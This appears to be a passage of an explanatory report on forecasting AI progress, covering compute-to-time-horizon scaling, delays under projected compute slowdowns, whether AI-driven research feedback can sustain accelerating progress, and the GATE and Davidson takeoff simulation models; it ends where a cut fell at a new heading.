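A power law implies that, among AI models with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope should also be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built in much the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

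They fitted one shared slope to 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906). The relation was roughly linear over about four orders of magnitude of compute but flattened at the top.

The flattening could come from how Meta trained its models. It trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had less text relative to its size than the smaller ones. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error with the best balance of model size and text. R² rose to 0.949, and they estimated ε at about 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Multiplying ε by 1 + r,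 or 1.95, gives 0.89, reasonably close to the multiple of about 1 in OpenAI's record.

With this ε, the model also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, since

g_A = g_h / ε − g_C

The result is 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement only weakly supports the model.

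The test supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it doesn't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish their model from others with a constant ε. A version of model Y in which algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate would pass equally well. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some flattening.

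To see how much the flattening could matter, they also fitted a curve in which ε falls as compute grows. This raised R² to 0.972 and made the forecast delays much longer. However, a falling ε should have slowed the horizon's growth even while compute kept growing at its old rate. METR's estimates since 2024 show faster growth, which is a reason to prefer the constant ε, at least for the period so far.

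### Delays under OpenAI's projection

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied future compute growth by the past ratio. They took OpenAI's projection of its spending through 2030 from a September 2025 article in The Information, and assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows.

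With a compute slowdown, the 50% time horizon is forecast to reach one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by only two years, or by seven if ε falls as compute grows.

A compute slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them take place after it begins. For example, going from a horizon of 2 hours to one of 167 hours, or one working month, takes 6.4 doublings, which is about 45 months at 7 months each. If the growth rate of compute halves after two years, 3.4 doublings are complete by then and the remaining 3.0 take 14 months each. The total is then about 65 months, a delay of about 21 months.

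The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it must grow more to reach the same length. The table assumes it starts at 30 minutes, which adds two doublings.

| Growth of R&D compute after two years | Horizon doubling time after two years | From 2 hours to 167 hours | From 30 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, as before | 7 months | 45 months | 59 months |
| 1.8-fold a year (half the growth rate) | 14 months | 65 months | 93 months |
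| 1.3-fold a year | 32 months | 118 months | 181 months |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if a company stopped increasing its spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so a constant budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before. The horizon would keep growing, but the two extra doublings at the higher reliability would take more than five years.

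### Trends that outlast changes in their inputs

Some forecasters think extending the past trend in a straight line still works better, even when they expect compute growth to slow. Their usual example is Moore's law, because chips kept doubling on schedule through the semiconductor industry's booms and slumps. Someone who had modeled chip progress as dependent on the industry's spending might have predicted changes in the trend that never happened.

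There are plausible reasons for such steadiness. Engineers must build and test one generation of tools before they can design the next, and extra money does little to speed this up, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation for ideas. Opposing forces may also cancel out, as when improvements become harder to find but better computers help engineers design better chips.

But if a complete halt in investment would stop progress, a moderate cut should usually slow it, unless something else speeds up to compensate. Investment in chips also grew over most of the life of Moore's law, so the law's survival doesn't show what a long slowdown would do. Short slowdowns are also hard to detect. Under the proportional model, halving the growth rate of compute for one year would leave the horizon 45 percent below its old path, a gap that could fall within METR's wide confidence intervals.

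The tests on Llama and Qwen also count against extending the straight line through a long slowdown. With the same algorithms, models trained with more compute had longer horizons, so slower growth in training compute weakens one source of improvement. Suppose training compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. If the growth rate of compute halved, efficiency would have to grow about 6.4-fold a year to keep the horizon on its line, at a time when laboratories were adding less compute for experiments.

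The recent record is a problem for both sides, because the horizon has grown faster since 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth. OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. With a multiple of 1, the horizon would double every six months, about twice as long as the 89 days that METR estimated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster progress to reasoning models. A change of method can therefore alter the multiple, which the proportional model treats as fixed.

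The 2033 forecast for a one-month horizon (167 hours) now looks too late. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is very uncertain, was 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings short of 167. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach 167 hours in early 2027. Even at the old pace of 207 days, it would do so around April 2028, near the start of the projected slowdown. If compute slows in 2028, most of the delay will probably fall on longer horizons, or on the same horizon at higher reliability.

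### Newer compute projections

OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times since the September 2025 projection. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes plans from early 2026 to spend $665 billion on training and operating models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion for training. In July, Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported that projected compute spending had risen from about $600 billion to about $750 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that month, but cautions that it includes infrastructure and may not be comparable with the $600 billion.

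Larger totals don't necessarily mean much shorter delays. They include compute for serving customers, while the model uses only R&D compute. A higher budget also has a limited effect unless it keeps growing faster. If OpenAI spent 43 percent more on R&D compute in each year, the difference between $600 billion and $856 billion, the horizon would grow by only half a doubling, or three and a half months of progress at the old pace.

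The yearly path of R&D spending matters more. The Decoder gives training costs of $32 billion for 2026 and about $65 billion for 2027. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* puts computing for AI research at $121 billion in 2028. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a second-hand summary, puts spending slightly higher in 2029 and below $100 billion in 2030, once "million" is corrected to "billion", an evident slip. These figures total about $440 billion. Spending roughly doubles in 2027 and nearly doubles again in 2028, then levels off in 2029 and falls in 2030.

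A weakness of the long-range forecasts is that one year of a company's financial plan can determine almost everything the model predicts for the 2030s. Whitfill and colleagues extended the 2029–2030 growth rate of compute indefinitely. In the newer figures, spending falls by nearly a fifth that year, so compute grows by only about 7 percent even with chips improving by 30 percent. Extending that rate would make the horizon double about once every ten years.

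The plan's forecast for its last year, 2030, may also be its least reliable. In three successive projections listed by The Decoder, OpenAI expected to generate about $40 billion in cash in 2030, while its forecast for 2028 worsened from a loss of $11 billion to a loss of $85 billion, and its forecast for 2029 went from a gain of $12 billion to a loss of $51 billion. The company may keep raising its spending for later years as they approach, as it has for nearer ones.

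The brokerage Bernstein calculated that OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts would cost $614 billion through 2030, according to 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. That is well below the company's plans, but yearly spending under the contracts rises to a peak of $184 billion in 2031. Delays or cancelled data centres could reduce these amounts.

Physical limits are a stronger reason to expect a slowdown than the financial plans. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so for a few years they can grow faster than the whole industry by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer gain share, 4-fold yearly growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level that may be around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch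 AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It also expects investors to check the returns on one expansion before paying for the next. Compute growth would then depend partly on how useful the latest AI models turn out to be, whereas Whitfill and colleagues treat the compute path as an outside input.

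## Estimating whether AI improvement sustains itself

The compute-slowdown forecast treats research effort as something a company buys. Once AI systems do part of the research, some of that effort comes from earlier progress instead. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues modelled this feedback to find out whether it is strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even when outside inputs such as human labour and compute stop growing. They avoid the better-known term "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it for very different things, including full automation of AI research. Automation alone doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI systems would still slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder to find.

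### A loop of elasticities

The model is a graph in which each arrow runs from an input to the quantity it affects, and the arrow's strength is an elasticity. The simplest version has a single loop, in which existing algorithmic efficiency, A, affects the speed of new discoveries, dA/dt, and those discoveries add to A. In the equation for ideas, that speed is proportional to A^(1−β), so the arrow from A to dA/dt has strength 1 − β.

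Progress accelerates without outside help if this strength is above 1, which means β is below zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of farming, semiconductors and software that estimate this strength to be below 1.

AI research adds a longer loop:

efficiency → capability → research effort → discovery → efficiency

The strength of a loop is the product of its arrows. Let k be the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, u the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and λ, as before, the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort. The total elasticity of discovery with respect to existing efficiency is the sum over both loops, so progress sustains its own acceleration if

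(1 − β) + λ · u · k > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β, which we assume is above zero, gives

r · u · k > 1, where r = λ/β

The condition needs only the return to research, r, and not λ and β separately.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues took k to be 6.5, their figure for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) points gained per unit of the logarithm of effective compute. On the same scale, u is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1. The condition is then

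1 × u × 6.5 > 1, or u > 0.15

For AI improvement to sustain itself under this structural model, one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer version made its research about 15 percent more productive.

To see whether actual gains come close, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent Claude Code and which scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. If that gain built up over the 16 points, then

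u = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The product r · u · k is 0.56, and staff would have had to report a gain of nearly 12-fold for it to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the loop's strength is 0.56 and a laboratory adds 1 percent to its human research effort, that effort eventually raises efficiency by 1 percent. The better AI then adds 0.56 percent to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 0.56 percent. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the gains level off at a total of about 2.3 percent.

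### How the verdict moves

The table changes one assumption at a time. The second column shows how much research effort must increase per ECI point for the condition to hold, and the third shows the estimated increase.

| Assumption changed | Required | Estimated | r · u · k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency has grown 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 8.7% | 0.64 |
| Efficiency has grown 10-fold a year | 7.3% | 8.7% | 1.18 |
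| k is 4.9, the average within the LLaMA families | 20% | 8.7% | 0.42 |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 15% | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which has a third of the weight in research effort | 15% | 2.9% | 0.19 |

Only the 10-fold rate reverses the verdict, and it doesn't fit with the other numbers. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, a k of 6.5 would imply a gain of about 25 ECI points a year, against about 15 observed. A higher rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to come with a lower k. The product of the two terms can be written directly as

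r · k = (ECI points a year from better algorithms) / (growth of research effort)

with growth measured in natural logarithms. If the total gain is 15 points, then 3-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold efficiency growth go with values of k of about 5.8, 3.9 and 3.3, and the required increase per point is 17, 12 and 11 percent. The large disagreement about algorithmic progress thus matters much less here than the table suggests.

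The growth of research effort matters more. If effort had doubled each year rather than tripled, perhaps because slower-growing academic research also contributes, the required increase would fall to 8 percent with 10-fold efficiency growth, slightly less than the 8.7 percent estimate.

The last row of the table follows from a caveat in the paper: AI's effect on research as a whole tends to be smaller than its effect on people's tasks, because labour is only one of the inputs. Making programmers faster doesn't make chips faster, for example. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. This correction alone leaves the loop about 5 times too weak to sustain itself, or about 11 times too weak if the productivity gain is twofold.

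### Cost shares as elasticities

As in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the weights are shares of research spending, which again assumes that laboratories minimise their costs. Cunningham and colleagues add inference compute as a third input, alongside staff and experimental compute. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished AI models, here as automated researchers. If inference compute takes 10 percent of the budget, increasing it by 10 percent raises research effort by about 1 percent.

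The same rule offers a way to estimate u without a survey. Cunningham and colleagues express effective AI labour as the amount of inference compute multiplied by capability to the power γ. Estimates of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. It follows that

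u = γ × (inference compute's share of research spending)

If inference accounts for 10 percent of research spending, u is between 1.5 and 3 percent, which is 5 to 10 times too low for the loop to sustain itself. Even with γ at the high end of its range, inference would need to account for at least half of research spending for u to reach the required 15 percent.

That is far below the estimate from Anthropic's staff. The survey may be exaggerated, or laboratories may not yet be spending enough on inference, in which case its cost share understates its value. There is some evidence that this spending is catching up quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But if this raised inference from 0.05 to 5 percent of spending, the cost-share rule implies that it added only about 5 percent to research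 effort, because inference had a tiny weight during most of the increase. Companies have not published the shares needed to do this calculation properly. The values of γ also combine two studies that used different tasks and older models.

### What surveys measure

According to METR (2026), the fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in more detail, asking separately about speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more the worker's output is worth. The answers can differ because people take on tasks they would have skipped if AI hadn't made them faster. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it.

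The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value is closer to what should go into the model, but people answering a company poll about general productivity are probably reporting speed.

METR also asked workers to estimate their gains at other dates. The medians were 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5-fold for March 2027. If the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, these answers imply increases of about 2.9 percent per point in the first year and 1.5 percent in the second. The increase per point therefore falls in the workers' answers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably rising.

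Even these lower figures may be too high. In METR's controlled experiment in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they needed by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and most participants did not work on frontier AI.

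In February, METR (2026) described selection problems in its later productivity trial and proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants comply. But comparing people with and without AI measures the total benefit of having AI, while u is the benefit of one more unit of capability. Measuring u directly would require giving some researchers a better model than others.

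### Parameters from before the change

Lucas's criticism applies here in an awkward form. Researchers want to know whether AI development is leaving its old pattern of steady growth, but they estimate r by assuming that growth is steady. From the equation for ideas, the growth rate of efficiency changes according to

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

The ratio g_A/g_R equals λ/β only when the left side is zero. Suppose that the true r is 1 and that both efficiency and research effort have been growing 3-fold a year. AI systems then contribute enough to make research effort grow 10-fold a year. Efficiency initially keeps growing 3-fold, so an analyst who divides the growth rates gets ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48. The estimated return to research is therefore about half its true value, and the feedback loop looks weaker just as it starts to work. Cunningham and colleagues say they don't expect the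 balanced-growth estimate to hold if AI pushes progress off its old path. They partly avoid the problem by using efficiency growth estimated in 2024, before coding agents took off, but this assumes that r hasn't changed since.

They also combine people, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that all of it affects discovery in the same way. This lets them apply a return estimated from human research to research by AI. The assumption may fail if AI systems are good at some kinds of discovery and poor at others.

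The 8.7 percent figure is also an average over the past 16 ECI points, whereas the condition depends on the value of the next one. If u started at zero and rose steadily to give that average, it would have crossed the 15 percent threshold about two points ago and reached 17 percent by the last point. A fourfold gain is therefore compatible with a loop that is already self-sustaining. There is some evidence that u has risen. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. With a twofold gain, however, a steady rise from zero would bring u to only 8.7 percent by the last point, which is below the threshold.

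The observed pace of progress, 15 points a year, provides a rough check. With a k of 6.5, past growth in compute and efficiency implies a gain of about 17 points a year before AI contributes to research. A loop of strength 0.56 would eventually raise this to 17 / (1 − 0.56), or about 39 points a year, while a loop of strength 0.19 would raise it to about 21. The higher figure is far above the observed pace, which is evidence against a fourfold gain in research effort. This evidence is not decisive, because coding agents are recent and the adjustment could take years if λ and β are small. METR has since measured a speed-up at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, so public scores may also lag behind progress inside a company.

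### The dispute over software feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that software improvements could accelerate AI progress even with a fixed stock of chips. They start from a future system that can do every task in AI research. Soon after someone develops it, the existing chips could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

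If AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to efficiency, then u · k equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Eth and Davidson compared growth in software efficiency in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system at a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

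They counted only people, however. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, research effort grew 2.3-fold a year if only staff count, and 3.2-fold with experimental compute included. With efficiency growing 3-fold, the strength of the loop after full automation is as follows:

| What counts as research effort | r | What rises with efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.32 | AI labour | 1.32 |
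| People and experimental compute | 0.94 | AI labour | 0.31 |
| People and experimental compute | 0.94 | AI labour and the number of experiments | 0.94 |

In the middle row, the number of experiments stays fixed, so AI systems can expand only the labour third of research effort. In the last row, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Eth and Davidson expect this, noting that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If useful experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, the middle row is more accurate. The calculation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, and the loop would weaken further if they were complements.

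Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop, as it now works, would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The cost-share calculation gives the same range if inference takes a tenth of research spending, and the survey figures give a similar one if labour has a third of the weight. Naam stresses how much of the research still needs people. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86 percent of the time. Anthropic's data show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

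Much of the gap between the two positions comes from u. Eth and Davidson calculate what happens after full automation, when u is high by assumption, while Naam bases his estimate on systems that still depend on human researchers. The feedback loop could therefore be weak today and strong later. But Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually and still doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, so they also disagree about r.

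An estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas supports Naam on this point. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026, reports that their economic model implies ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes β positive, which Eth and Davidson also accept, but it doesn't determine whether r is above 1. The essay also reports Dwarkesh Patel's opposing argument that AI research, like mathematics, has many problems with checkable answers, and that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If labour is only one input, that multiple greatly overstates the effect on research effort.

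Training time is another obstacle. In the equations, every improvement in efficiency immediately makes AI researchers better, but a laboratory may need months to train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that capability can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes at least three months, at most eight fit into two years, though progress could still be faster than exponential. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs.

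### Narrow gains, spurts and fixed compute

The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at everything, so Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability contributes to AI research, and broad capability raises economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency. Broad capability could lag if, for example, it depended on data that better algorithms can't replace. Public benchmark scores mix the two, so the ECI may be a poor measure of the capability that matters for the loop.

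An acceleration may also be temporary. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only double total efficiency. Progress would look self-sustaining for a while and then stall unless AI began to improve the other stage too. Early results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, show a similar pattern. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

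Calculating the loop at fixed compute raises a problem of its own. Using a k of 6.5 for algorithms assumes that a doubling of efficiency helps exactly as much as a doubling of training compute. If some algorithms pay off only at large scale, this is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, C) · C

where C is training compute. If C is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. After that point the arrow from efficiency to capability has a strength of zero until the laboratory gets more compute, and a loop that was self-sustaining under growing compute would stop under a freeze. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale precisely because compute was growing. Researchers facing a long freeze would have a reason to look for algorithms that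 use small training runs well. The value of k under a compute cap could thus depend on the cap itself.

### Loops through the economy

More capable AI also generates revenue, which pays for more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between research sectors. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit at a finite date. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough.

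In the simplest case, where revenue pays only for training compute, the condition becomes

r · u · k + y · k > 1

where y is the proportional increase in revenue per ECI point. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold a year. If rising capability caused all of this growth, at 15 points a year, y would be ln 3 / 15, or 0.073, and the second term would be 0.48. Adding it to the 0.56 from the staff survey gives 1.04, just above the threshold. With the lower value of 0.19, the total is only 0.66.

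This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since revenue also grows because customers take time to adopt products that already exist. Investors also fund much of companies' compute, so spending depends on their expectations as well as on revenue. The economic loop is also slow, because it includes building chip factories, power plants and data centres. Still, the calculation shows that a software loop below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration while companies are free to expand their compute. A cap on compute would remove the economic term and leave the software loop, so the cap could matter more than its direct effect on the next training run suggests.

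### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data that they think companies could share publicly:

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | recent growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training | whether k is the same for algorithms and compute |
| Spending on staff, data, experiments and inference over time | cost shares and the growth of research effort |
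| Staff by seniority, with researchers separated from engineers | growth of research labour |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | growth of research effort by another route |
| Share of technical advances that AI systems produced | u |
| Randomised trials of the productivity gained from extra capability | u |
| Returns to spending on AI agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | u, and whether returns to AI labour fall quickly |

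Inference's share of research spending is probably the most useful number that a company could easily publish. Companies already have the accounts needed to calculate it, and it would help estimate u. Existing estimates of u range from about 1.5 to 9 percent per ECI point, a wider spread than most of the disagreement about r · k. A trial that gave teams successive models at random would be better evidence, because estimating u from the spending share assumes that the company spends its budget optimally.

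Monthly figures from before and after the rise of coding agents might also separate λ from β, because research effort then departed from its earlier trend. If AI caused a large jump in effort, how long efficiency took to respond would provide the missing information, as long as the company had measured effort and efficiency since before the change began.

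## Simulation models of AI development: GATE and the AI Futures model

AI companies have not published most of the numbers that forecasters would need to estimate how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Some forecasters instead choose plausible values, put them into a larger system of equations and simulate the consequences year by year. Economists call this way of choosing values calibration. The values come from other studies, from a few facts that the model has to reproduce, or from judgement. In estimation, by contrast, a researcher looks for the parameter values that best fit a set of data and uses the same data to measure how uncertain those values are. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 2.58, with its standard error, is an example of estimation.

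A calibrated model can include mechanisms for which hardly any data exist, such as research by AI systems that nobody has built yet, but its range of results then mostly reflects the modeller's uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for instance, needs a number that depends on how quickly trained judges can tell human writing from AI writing. Reliable data did not exist, so Epoch AI polled its staff and used their opinions to set a median of 53.1, with a 70 percent chance of a value between 9.84 and 290.

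### Distance and speed in Davidson's takeoff model

Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Project's model both build on a 2023 report that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He divided the distance between these milestones by the speed of progress. The distance, which he called the effective FLOP gap, is the factor by which effective compute has to grow to get from one to the other. His best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. If human investment raised the effective compute of the largest training run by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take eight years.

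Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates the speed instead of assuming it. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines economic models of automation with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimates the compute needed for advanced AI by comparison with the human brain. Spending on software and hardware research improves both, with diminishing returns. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without this feedback and 5 years with it.

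He then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random and solves the model for each draw. The median fell to about 3 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. About a year of the reduction came from excluding combinations in which fully capable AI needs little compute but the gap before it is large, which is logically impossible. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduced the median by roughly another year. The forecast therefore depends on how the ranges judged plausible for the inputs are combined, as well as on the best guess for each input.

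### From compute to output in GATE

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes compute, automation and economic modules that form a loop.

In the compute module, investment is spent on either chips or research. Algorithmic efficiency A follows the equation for ideas, with research spending as research effort, and hardware efficiency has an equation of the same form. Both growth rates also fall as each technology approaches its ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, progress is half as fast as it would be without one. Gains in algorithmic efficiency apply to every chip in use, but gains in hardware efficiency apply only to newly purchased chips. Chips lose about 30 percent of their capacity a year, and the cost of expanding the stock rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion,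 because factories take time to build.

A model that uses total spending as its research input doesn't have to specify how well AI labour can replace experimental compute. Epoch AI suggests that users who expect human researchers to be a bottleneck choose a lower λ. A lower λ slows research in general, but it can't reproduce a bottleneck that appears only when labour grows much faster than compute.

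The automation module converts effective compute into the fraction f of work tasks that AI can perform. Let T be the effective compute at which AI can do everything, G the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ the fraction already automated. Below T/10^G, f stays at f₀. Between that point and T,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + G) / G

Here C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for letting the finished model run longer on hard tasks. If running the model 100 times longer helps as much as using 10 times more training compute, a training run of 10³⁰ operations counts as 10³¹ with that extra running time.

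If T is 10³⁶, G is 4 and f₀ is 10 percent, automation starts to rise at 10³² and reaches 55 percent at 10³⁴. With a G of 8, it starts to rise at 10²⁸ and reaches about 78 percent at 10³⁴, but each tenfold increase in compute adds half as much. Epoch AI calibrates f₀ so that the model reproduces the share of world output that now goes to computing. No comparable fact determines T or G, so users choose them from wide ranges.

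In the economic module, AI "digital workers" and people perform tasks, and their work combines with capital and natural resources to produce output. Tasks complement one another, so those that AI can't yet do limit output. People whose tasks AI takes over either move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce, depending on the setting the user chooses. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which advance AI development further.

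### One planner in place of many firms

A single imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. The planner also divides compute between training models and running them. These choices are made to maximize the value of present and future consumption.

GATE partly answers the Lucas critique, because investment in the model responds to what the planner expects instead of continuing a past trend. If a tax on chips will begin in five years, the planner has a reason to buy more chips beforehand, and a temporary tax produces a different response from a permanent one. Whitfill and colleagues' compute forecast can't capture either effect, because it takes future spending from a company's plan. But GATE treats T, G, λ and β as unaffected by policy, so it can't show researchers adapting their methods to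 a long shortage of chips.

The planner's expectations are also too accurate. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each stage of automation requires and invests accordingly. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's article announcing the model, reports that under default settings the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

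An optional add-on replaces this certainty with beliefs that investors revise as they see results. Suppose they think full automation might take either 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ operations. If a training run reaches 10³⁰ and most tasks still need people, they rule out the lower figure and expect less from the next expansion. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce early investment and slow automation. With this add-on, a cap on the size of training runs would also prevent investors from learning what larger runs would do.

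No actual investor has the planner's goal. A company cares about its own profits and ignores benefits to customers or to rivals who copy its discoveries, so it invests too little. But it may invest heavily to overtake a competitor, even if the world gains little from having a similar AI model two months earlier. A second add-on lets users reduce the planner's valuation of research to imitate underinvestment, but it doesn't represent a race between companies. The user must also supply the size of the reduction, even though a policy such as stronger patent protection could change it.

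Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. This makes the model least useful for evaluating policies that affect only some developers. If one country limits its companies' compute, foreign rivals may expand to take their customers or slow down because they have less competition. A model with one decision-maker has no rivals, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. It is better suited to questions such as how a worldwide tax on chips would change total investment.

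### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures model

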